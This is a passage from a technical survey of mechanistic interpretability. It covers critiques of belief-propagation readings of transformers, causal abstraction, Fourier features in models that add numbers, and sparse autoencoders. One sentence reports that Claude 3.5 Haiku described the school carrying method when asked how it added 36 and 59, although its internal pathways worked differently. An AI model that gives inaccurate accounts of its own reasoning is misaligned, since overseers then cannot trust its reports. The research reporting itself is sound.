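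Conversely, by the uniqueness theorem, a sigmoid transformer that gives exact posteriors for all inputs must have these weights. In the feed-forward layer, the sigmoid gives different outputs for different inputs, so exact posteriors require w₀u + w₁v + b to equal u + v for all log-odds u and v. Both weights must therefore be 1 and the bias must be 0.

### Random weights and nameless nodes

With weights of −3 and 0.2 and a bias of 5, Coppola's formula combines the beliefs 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.73, whereas the correct result is 0.903. Under the general theorem, both calculations count as a round of weighted belief propagation. Like the general constructions in the first section, the theorem also holds for random weights, so it cannot explain what training added.

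Coppola anticipates the objection in a section headed "Why This Is Not Trivial". He has already called the proof "definitional", because he builds the implicit graph to match the transformer's computation. He answers that the match is informative because engineers designed transformers to process sequences, not to pass messages. He says the feed-forward layer computes exactly the combination his graphical model requires, attention performs exactly the gathering step, and the residual stream ensures that both beliefs are present before the feed-forward layer combines them.

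Even a perfect match of this kind would not give the nodes a meaning. In the heart example, C means that the patient has the condition, so a hospital could check how many patients with a posterior of 0.24 turn out to have it. A node in the implicit graph is a position in a text, and its belief is the number the residual stream holds there in what Coppola calls the "relevant dimension". He does not say what this number is the probability of, so no observation could show that it is wrong. The attention weights also change with each prompt, so the same network has a different graph for each one, although Coppola writes the graph as a function of the network's trained weights alone.

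### Where the match breaks down

The paper defines the feed-forward layer as σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), which has no step that converts probabilities to logits (log-odds). If a sigmoid unit adds the beliefs 0.8 and 0.7 without first converting them, it computes σ(1.5), or 0.82, instead of the correct 0.90. The inner layer can only approximate the logits, because a weighted sum of finitely many sigmoids is bounded, while logits grow without limit as a probability approaches 1.

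Belief propagation must also account for how reliable each link is. In the heart example, the message of 0.8 about the rise becomes 0.74 about the condition, because some patients with the condition have no rise. Coppola's exact rule adds the neighbours' beliefs without this conversion, so it uses 0.8 and gives a posterior of 0.31 instead of the correct 0.24. A weight of about 0.75 on the log-odds would correct this case, but it would turn a message of 0.95 into 0.90, when the correct value is 0.86.

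The same gap appears in the paper's main experiment. Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random graphs, each with two yes-or-no variables and one link, and tested it on 2,000 more. Its outputs differed from the exact posteriors by 0.00075 on average. But all beliefs start at 0.5, and the rule combines two beliefs of 0.5 into 0.5. Exact posteriors such as 0.73 come from the four numbers in the link's table, which the rule doesn't use.

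Each of these posteriors is the sum of two numbers in the table divided by the sum of all four, and Coppola trained the network on the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that a small transformer can learn this ratio. The network also used ReLU, while the theorems require the sigmoid. Coppola acknowledges that a ReLU network may reach the right outputs without computing the quantities in his proof.

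A separate problem is that the attention weights in the construction theorem can select the wrong token. To find a neighbour, a head multiplies one number from the current token (the query) by one number from each of the others (the keys). Coppola states that the product is highest where the two numbers match. But for a query of 0.5 and keys of 0, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the head selects the key of 1 instead of the matching 0.5. Storing each index as a direction in two dimensions would fix this, because the dot product of two vectors of equal length is highest when they point the same way. With that change, a transformer could probably approximate belief propagation closely. But the uniqueness theorem requires the single-number version, so its claim about attention cannot be right as stated.

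Language models differ from Coppola's transformer in further ways. Smooth activation functions such as GELU can output values below 0 or above 1. A layer also adds its output to the residual stream, so a belief of 0.8 followed by an output of 0.7 leaves 1.5, which is not a probability. Normalisation also changes the numbers, since dividing 0.8 and 0.7 by their root mean square gives 1.06 and 0.93. Each unit of a wide feed-forward layer combines all the numbers at its position, not just two beliefs. A language model may still compute posteriors in some other encoding, but only measurements like those in the last section could establish that.

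### Machine-checked proofs and hallucination

Coppola describes the theorems as "formally verified" in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms it is given. It cannot confirm that the code defines belief propagation in the usual way, and it accepts an author's own axioms without proof. The strength of the verification therefore depends on the axioms behind each theorem, which readers can check because Coppola has published the code and Lean can list them. Verification adds little to the general theorem, which is true by definition.

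Coppola also concludes that a transformer with the constructed weights cannot hallucinate on a tree-shaped knowledge base. Hallucination here means a belief that differs from the posterior given that knowledge base, so the conclusion only restates that the transformer computes this posterior exactly. If the knowledge base contains the wrong dose for a drug, the transformer will give the wrong dose, and this will not count as a hallucination. Coppola adds that there is no fact of the matter about whether an ordinary language model's outputs are correct, because nobody has declared its concepts. But a pharmacist can check whether a dose the model gives is correct without knowing anything about the model's concepts.

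### More careful statements

In June 2026, Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, proved a conditional result. If a transformer's internal update satisfies a certain equation, then it equals the Bayesian posterior, except possibly on observations with zero probability. The equation requires that, for every observation and hypothesis,

P(observation) × (the update's probability for the hypothesis) = prior × likelihood.

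In the heart example, the alarm sounds with probability 0.308, and the condition and the alarm occur together with probability 0.074. If the update gives the condition a probability of u after an alarm, the equation requires 0.308u = 0.074, so u is 0.24. This equation is Bayes' rule before dividing by the probability of the alarm, so the conclusion is hardly stronger than the assumption. Yang calls the equation the "sole substantive condition" and leaves open the empirical question of whether any trained transformer satisfies it. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

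Yang's definitions also don't support the abstract's claim that the transformer's forward computation is a Bayesian update. In the proof, the attention and feed-forward layers make up the likelihood, which goes from a hidden cause to an observation. The update goes from the observation back to the cause. It is a separate component, and the proof doesn't specify how it works.

An exact match between a neural network and a graphical model can require infinite trees, like those of Li, Thomson and colleagues mentioned in the first section. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no variable H is true with probability 0.5. A second variable is true with probability σ(4), or 0.98, when H is true, and σ(0), or 0.5, when it is not. The correct probability for the second variable is the average, 0.74. A neural network passes on the 0.5 and computes σ(4 × 0.5), or 0.88, instead.

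Li and colleagues remove the discrepancy by changing the graph. They replace H with many independent copies and divide its weight among them. The correct probability is 0.81 with two copies and approaches the network's answer, 0.88, as the number of copies grows. The network's calculation is therefore exact for a graph with infinitely many variables, but it is still off by 0.14 for the original graph, which someone might have proposed as a description of real patients.

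Wu and Tu's *Probabilistic Transformer* (2023) starts from a random field, a graphical model whose links have no direction. In their model of sentences, each word has a hidden label and a hidden grammatical link to another word. Mean-field inference estimates both by treating the hidden variables as independent and repeatedly updating each one's probabilities using averages over the others. This calculation resembles a transformer's. The probability that one word depends on another is a softmax of matching scores, like an attention weight. In the first section's attention example, the weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would be the probabilities that the current word depends on each of the two earlier words.

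A linguist could compare these probabilities with the grammar of real sentences. Wu and Tu reported that their model was competitive with transformers on small and medium-sized datasets. Their interpretation applies to the network they designed. A standard transformer has the same softmax, but nothing in its training requires its attention weights to describe grammar.

*Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) derives attention from max-product belief propagation, which is max-sum inference without the logarithms. Each position stores the most probable value of a latent variable. The derivation approximates the logarithm of every incoming message by a parabola around its peak. The sum of these parabolas peaks at the average of their peaks, weighted by precision, which is how sharply each parabola curves. If two messages peak at 4 and 8 and the second is three times as precise,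 the combined peak is at 7, which is also the output of the attention layer in the first section's example.

Attention therefore has at least three probabilistic interpretations.

| Account | What a position stores | What an attention weight means |
|---|---|---|
| Coppola | The probability that a statement is true | The strength of a link in the graph |
| Wu and Tu | Probabilities for a word's hidden labels | The probability of a grammatical link |
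| *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* | The most probable value of a latent variable | The relative precision of a message |

The arithmetic of attention doesn't favour any of them, and they disagree about what the numbers in the residual stream are.

### Any algorithm on any network

Researchers often use causal abstraction to decide whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They write the algorithm as a graph of intermediate variables and choose an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into those variables and back. They then change a variable inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In an interchange intervention, the new value is taken from a run on a different input.

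For the example network, the algorithm might be "find the largest jump and refer if it exceeds 2". A flat trace gives a pooled activation of 0 and no referral. If we replace this activation with the pooled activation of 2 from the trace (0, 0, 3, 1), the score becomes 1 and the network recommends a referral, as the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts.

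This is a stronger test than decoding a variable. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test can become meaningless if the alignment map is too powerful. The usual definition requires the map to be one-to-one, so that it translates in both directions, but doesn't require it to be simple.

Suppose a layer holds only a copy of two input bits. The map 00 → 00, 01 → 11, 10 → 10, 11 → 01 is one-to-one, and the first digit of its output is the XOR of the two bits. Under this map, the layer already counts as representing XOR, even though the map computes it.

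Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from some activation. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and write back an activation that leads to the required output.

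Experiments confirmed this. One task was to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. Earlier work with linear maps found the first layer easier to align with the proposed algorithms. With more powerful maps, this pattern disappeared, and accuracy exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, and aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A perfect score with an unrestricted map therefore doesn't show that a network can do a task, let alone how it does it.

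Limiting the map to linear functions blocks this proof. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

A simple map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found many interpretations of their XOR network, described in the first section, even though those interpretations used only logic gates.

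Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy on the sentence task. This gives defenders of causal abstraction a partial answer, because even if a perfect map always exists, how complex it must be can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

### Restrictions that make a mapping informative

Researchers could report the simplest map from activations to variables that reaches a given accuracy, and the result for the same architecture with random weights. They can also decide what the variables mean, and calculate their correct values, before they look at the activations. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for transformers trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. Linear formulas predicted the messages of belief propagation from the transformers' layers,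 and the errors varied across layers much as they did when one theoretical network was used to predict another. The test could have failed, because the correct messages were known and the map was simple.

A restricted comparison can also show that an activation is not a probability. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small trained transformers that had to infer a hidden cause from its effects. The exact belief could take five values, but the networks' version took only three after the attention layer: a value for evidence in favor of a hypothesis, another for evidence against it, and zero when two effects disagreed. The attention layer averaged the two tokens, which lost the amount of evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence that would each justify a belief of 0.8 should together give 0.94, but averaging them gives 0.8 again.

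Coppola also predicts that transformers trained to reason over a structured knowledge base will have attention heads that match a single index and feed-forward weights that combine log-odds. Researchers could test this in the same way, by looking for these patterns in trained weights and using random weights for comparison. They could then change one decoded belief and check whether the next one moves by the right amount. In the example with two tests, lowering the first belief from 0.8 to 0.5 should lower the combined belief from 0.903 to 0.7.

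## Fourier components in language models that add numbers

Arithmetic, like data from a known graphical model, has intermediate values that researchers can check, such as the last digit of a sum. Several groups have found that networks store numbers as combinations of a few waves, which vary with the number rather than with position in an image. Researchers feed a network 0, 1, 2 and so on, record an activation for each, and treat the list of activations as a signal. If the activation is high for every even number and low for every odd one, the signal has a strong component of period 2.

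### Numbers as angles

A network can store a number n as an angle of 360n/T degrees on a circle of period T, using two activations for the cosine and sine of the angle. On a circle of period 10, ten steps of 36 degrees return to the start, so 6, 36 and 136 share an angle. Adding angles therefore gives modular addition, in which sums wrap around, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The table shows how this works for 36 + 59.

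| Period of the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The last circle would be enough if its angles were exact. But its numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 5 degrees gives 94 or 96 instead of 95. The digits on the circle of period 10 are 36 degrees apart, so the same error doesn't change the digit. A network can therefore take the last digit from a short-period circle and combine it with a coarse estimate of size. If the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92, the answer must be 95 rather than 85 or 105.

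Since the activations hold cosines and sines, the network needs a formula to add the angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The digits 6 and 9 have the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.81, −0.59), and the angle-addition formula gives (−1, 0), the point at 180 degrees. The formula multiplies activations that come from different numbers. A weighted sum can't do this, so attention or the activation functions must do the multiplication.

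### Five frequencies in a small transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b mod 113, the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon fitted the training pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got the other pairs right.

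To see what it had learned, they applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each input. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the angle makes k full turns as the input runs from 0 to 113. The network's score for each candidate answer c is approximately

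Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and each αₖ is a fitted weight. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. An answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998 from frequency 14, which is almost as much. But if the weights are equal, its total over all five frequencies is only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network did clearly worse. Removing all the other frequencies cut its loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the cosines and sines. Removing those directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for random guessing.

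Nanda and colleagues also measured the loss during training with only the five frequencies kept, and it began to fall well before the network's accuracy on new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came after the algorithm had formed, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. The researchers could not predict when the improvement would happen, and their measures apply only to small networks on this task. The single-frequency formula also did not closely fit 79 of the 512 feed-forward units.

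### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can represent numbers on the same circles but add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, learned a method they call the Pizza.

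The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. For 6 and 9 on a circle of period 10, the midpoint is (0, −0.59), at 270 degrees, which is half the sum of the two points' angles (540 degrees). The midpoint for 2 and 3 is at 90 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side, and both sums end in 5. The network therefore only has to find the line, which takes absolute values instead of products. A pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

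The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 7, although the sums differ. The formula for the scores reflects this weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is 2πk/59. The extra factor shrinks to zero for opposite numbers.

Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. Since a formula for the wrong algorithm can explain that much, a high percentage is weak evidence for a formula until someone has tested the alternatives. This network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because different circles fail on different pairs.

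Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others learned methods without circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers the known variants. That algorithm may describe all of these networks, but an engineer who wants to predict which pairs a particular network gets wrong still needs to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

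### Filtering a language model

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so it was not obvious that language models would use circles for it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.74% of test questions correctly.

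The researchers converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers and applied a Fourier transform to those scores. Components with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. To test what these components do, the researchers filtered the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. One filter removed low-frequency components, defined as those with periods longer than about 10.4, and the other removed those with shorter periods.

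| Layers filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| Feed-forward | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Without low frequencies in the feed-forward layers, the model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, and attention layers mainly find its remainders.

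The roles of attention and the feed-forward layers partly overlap. Filtering out high frequencies lowers accuracy by about 21 points when done only in attention, 2 when done only in the feed-forward layers, and 73 when done in both. The feed-forward layers must therefore be able to make up for much of what attention loses.

Zhou and colleagues traced the Fourier components to pre-training on ordinary text. When they trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, it showed no strong high-frequency components and reached only 94.44% accuracy, with many answers off by one. GPT-2-small reached 53.95% from scratch but 100% in all five runs when it started with pre-trained number embeddings. These embeddings contain more than Fourier components, so the experiment doesn't show that the Fourier components alone were responsible for the improvement.

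For models that researchers could query but not inspect, they looked at mistakes in addition. All of GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, which is consistent with getting the last digit right and the overall size of the sum wrong. However, a pupil who forgets to carry also misses by 10 or 100, so this pattern is weak evidence that the model uses Fourier components.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) combines a number's size and remainders in one formula. It describes a number *a* by nine values: *a* itself, and its cosine and sine on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single circle, the points would form a helix. A fitted table of weights converts the nine values into a residual stream.

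They tested this on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which had correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums of two numbers below 100. They ran a model on a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the stream at that number with the helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised GPT-J's score for the correct answer. For comparison, they also inserted the real activations and a nine-number summary of them from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which data vary most.

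| Task | Real activations | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. PCA does better on three other tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may also store numbers in other ways.

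In GPT-J, they found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the feed-forward units were enough for 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these units with formulas based on the helix preserved roughly three quarters of their performance.

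Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The Pizza algorithm also produces the cosine and sine of the sum, so finding a helix for the sum does not show which of the two the model uses. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. The results cover only numbers that the model processes as a single token. Gemma-2-9B, which processes each digit separately, must need extra steps.

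The two papers also disagree about what the layers do. Zhou and colleagues attribute the computation of remainders mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find that attention mostly moves numbers and the feed-forward layers add them. This may be only because they studied different models, or it may be because filtering attention damages digits that attention only carries from one position to another.

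Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models in 2024 and, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, argued that the models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic, only a collection of rules of thumb in particular units. This view may be closer to Kantamneni and Tegmark's than it sounds, because a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 could be following a rule of thumb or reading a position on a circle.

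### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through the units of a more readable replacement model. These units, called features, often respond to a recognisable pattern. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how to train the replacement to imitate the original model's feed-forward layers.

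The graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for the last digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

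The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The experiment changed the original model's output, so it is stronger evidence than the graph alone.

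The split into rough size and exact last digit agrees well with Zhou and colleagues. But Lindsey and colleagues explain the last digit with a memorised table that has an entry for each pair of digits, rather than with a rotation. A Fourier transform can't easily distinguish the two, since a feature that is active for every number ending in 6 also repeats with period 10. Interventions could distinguish them, because suppressing the entry for 6 and 9 should affect only sums of numbers ending in those digits, while damaging a circle of period 10 should affect the last digit of every sum.

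Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the attention weights as given. They leave to future work how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition and which numbers to add.

### Waves that carry no usable remainder

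In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found strong Fourier components of period 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They also found them in GloVe, a much older set of word embeddings, and in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The components alone are not evidence of arithmetic, because they appear even in these counts, which cannot perform addition.

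The researchers proved that such a component is necessary but not sufficient for a linear formula to read off a number's remainder. Suppose a network stores each number from 0 to 9 as a single value equal to the number itself. The odd numbers average 5 and the even ones 4, so the signal has a component of period 2. But odd and even numbers alternate along the number line, so no threshold separates them.

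Fu and colleagues then trained networks with about 300 million parameters on the same text. A linear formula recovered the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM's embeddings scored at chance, although their period-10 component was stronger. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number appeared overall, a transformer still learned the components, but a linear formula could no longer recover the remainders.

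Fu and colleagues, four of whom wrote the 2024 paper, criticise both that paper and the work by Nanda and colleagues for inferring modular structure from Fourier spectra. They are right to warn against this inference, but both earlier studies also removed components and measured the loss in performance, so their conclusions don't rest on spectra alone.

Later work has adopted such checks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests five selected components in small models trained on modular addition and subtraction. It finds them sufficient by keeping only those components, and necessary by removing them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama reuses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, rather than, for example, a circle of period 12 for months. The paper fits formulas for circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on addition problems, then uses them to change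 the activations on the cyclic tasks. The answers move towards the chosen numbers, which is good evidence for the account because the formulas were fitted on a different task.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features similar to those in language models in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) builds circular features into a language model's number inputs, with periods from a thousandth to a trillion, and adds separate terms for size and sign.

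### Why arithmetic suits Fourier analysis

Numbers have a natural order, and shifting the two numbers being added along that order changes their sum in a regular way. In base 10, the last digit also repeats every ten numbers. Fourier analysis describes this kind of regularity. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

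A network can multiply by adding if it puts the numbers in a different order. In arithmetic mod 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 6 by 4, a network can add their places in this list, 3 and 4, to get 7. The list has six entries, so place 7 is place 1 again, and the answer is 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication learned this method. Its embeddings seemed to contain every frequency when researchers listed the numbers in the usual order, but only a few when they used the order of the powers, so they had to know the structure of the task to see it in the network.

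Most inputs to a medical recommendation have no such order. Any list has a Fourier transform, but for a list of symptoms the result depends on the arbitrary order in which someone wrote them down. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that number embeddings concentrate in a few Fourier components, while the embeddings of other word pieces are spread much more evenly. In a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, features for pregnancy and high blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers identified these features by their meaning, and their explanation did not involve Fourier periods.

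Numerical inputs don't guarantee periodic components either. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* predicts none for finding the larger of two numbers, because that answer depends on order and not on a remainder. The example network also makes a comparison, and its recommendation changes only once, at 2, as the largest jump in the trace grows. If a language model adds up a patient's daily doses, researchers could look for circles that give the last digit of the total, but they would need to look for something else to find out how the model decides that the total is too high.

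## Sparse dictionaries fitted to the activations of language models

Researchers can learn patterns from a language model's activations when they can't use Fourier analysis to tell which patterns to look for, as with symptoms and diagnoses. They fit a dictionary that can rebuild the activations for any word from a few of its atoms, which this field calls features. They then work out what each feature means from the texts in which it is active.

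### More features than dimensions

The case for this method rests on superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has activations. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set it out in 2022. On this view, every feature has its own direction d, and the layer's activations x are a weighted sum of the directions:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N,

where each weight z is the strength of one feature.

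A layer with two activations could represent three features by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0) for pregnancy, (−0.5, 0.87) for high blood pressure and (−0.5, −0.87) for tennis. A text about only one of them is easy to recognise from the two activations. A text about all three gives (0, 0), the same as a text about none. The arrangement therefore works only if few features are present at once.

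Neither activation has a single meaning here. The first rises with pregnancy and falls with the other two features. Superposition would explain why so many units in real networks respond to unrelated things, such as the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions in activation space instead of studying units one at a time.

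A layer with M activations can have at most M exactly perpendicular directions. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) link superposition to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with M.

### From photographs to language models

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse dictionary from natural photographs. Its atoms resembled the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Sparse coding of this kind alternates between searching for the best sparse code for each example while the dictionary is fixed and improving the dictionary while the codes are fixed.

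A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single layer, the encoder. A second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the code:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),

x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

The columns of W_d are the dictionary, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

O'Neill and colleagues keep every dictionary column at length 1 so that training cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking the code and enlarging the columns. The encoder has the same form as the first step of iterative thresholding, but its weights are learned freely.

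The penalty also shrinks the values in the code. If a single feature has a true strength of 3 and λ is 1, the loss (3 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 2.5. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic were among the first to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. Bricken's group decomposed the activations of 512 feed-forward units in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, and Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on those of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the Claude 3 Sonnet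 features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, and others concerned deception, bias or dangerous content.

Templeton's group also steered the model by fixing the values of features. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction affects the output, but weaker evidence for the dictionary as a whole, because Golden produced a similar fixation in Gemma 3 without a dictionary, using a table computed from one phrase.

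### What recovery would require

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Applied to superposition, the features are the signal and the activations are the measurements. With N possible features, of which at most K are present, recovery is possible with high probability if

M > C · K ln(N/K)

for some constant C. The directions must also satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that any small group of them is close to perpendicular.

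O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,896 features on a layer of GPT-2 Small that has 768 activations. About 36 features were active per token. If the model itself has N = 16,896 features, with K = 36 active per token, then K ln(N/K) is about 221. The condition requires the number of activations to be at least C times this value, so it holds as long as C is below about 3.5.

The guarantee of Papyan and colleagues is stricter because it covers the worst case. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap μ between any two of 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions is at least 0.035. The condition s < ½(1 + 1/μ) then allows at most 14 active features, fewer than half of the 36 the autoencoder used.

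Both results also assume a known dictionary, whereas an SAE has to learn it. They also assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. The helix for numbers is one exception, because representing a number's place on a circle takes two directions together.

### Why one pass falls short

In the two-dimensional example, a text about pregnancy and high blood pressure, each with strength 1, produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). An encoder that uses the three directions as its weights computes (0.5, 0.5, −1), which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right features are active, but at half their strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the strengths for this text, but would give pregnancy a strength of 2 instead of 1 in a text about pregnancy alone.

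True sparse coding avoids this difficulty. The three directions add up to zero, so every code that reproduces the activations has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). The smallest one without negative entries is (1, 1, 0), which is the correct code.

Amortised inference uses one learned function in place of a separate search for every input, and the resulting loss of quality is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as this kind of inference and points out that the encoder estimates a list of weights, not a posterior. A feature activation of 0.5 is therefore not a probability of one half.

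O'Neill and colleagues proved that no encoder with one weighted sum per feature and a ReLU can recover every sparse code when the number of features, N, exceeds the number of activations, M. For example, the sum for pregnancy must be 1 when pregnancy is present alone and still 1 when high blood pressure is added, so high blood pressure must contribute exactly zero. The same argument applies to every pair of features, so the encoder would have to separate all N features without interference, which is impossible because M activations cannot carry N independent values.

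This result rules out exact recovery of all sparse codes in one pass. An encoder can still do well on typical texts, and the argument does not apply to methods that take several steps.

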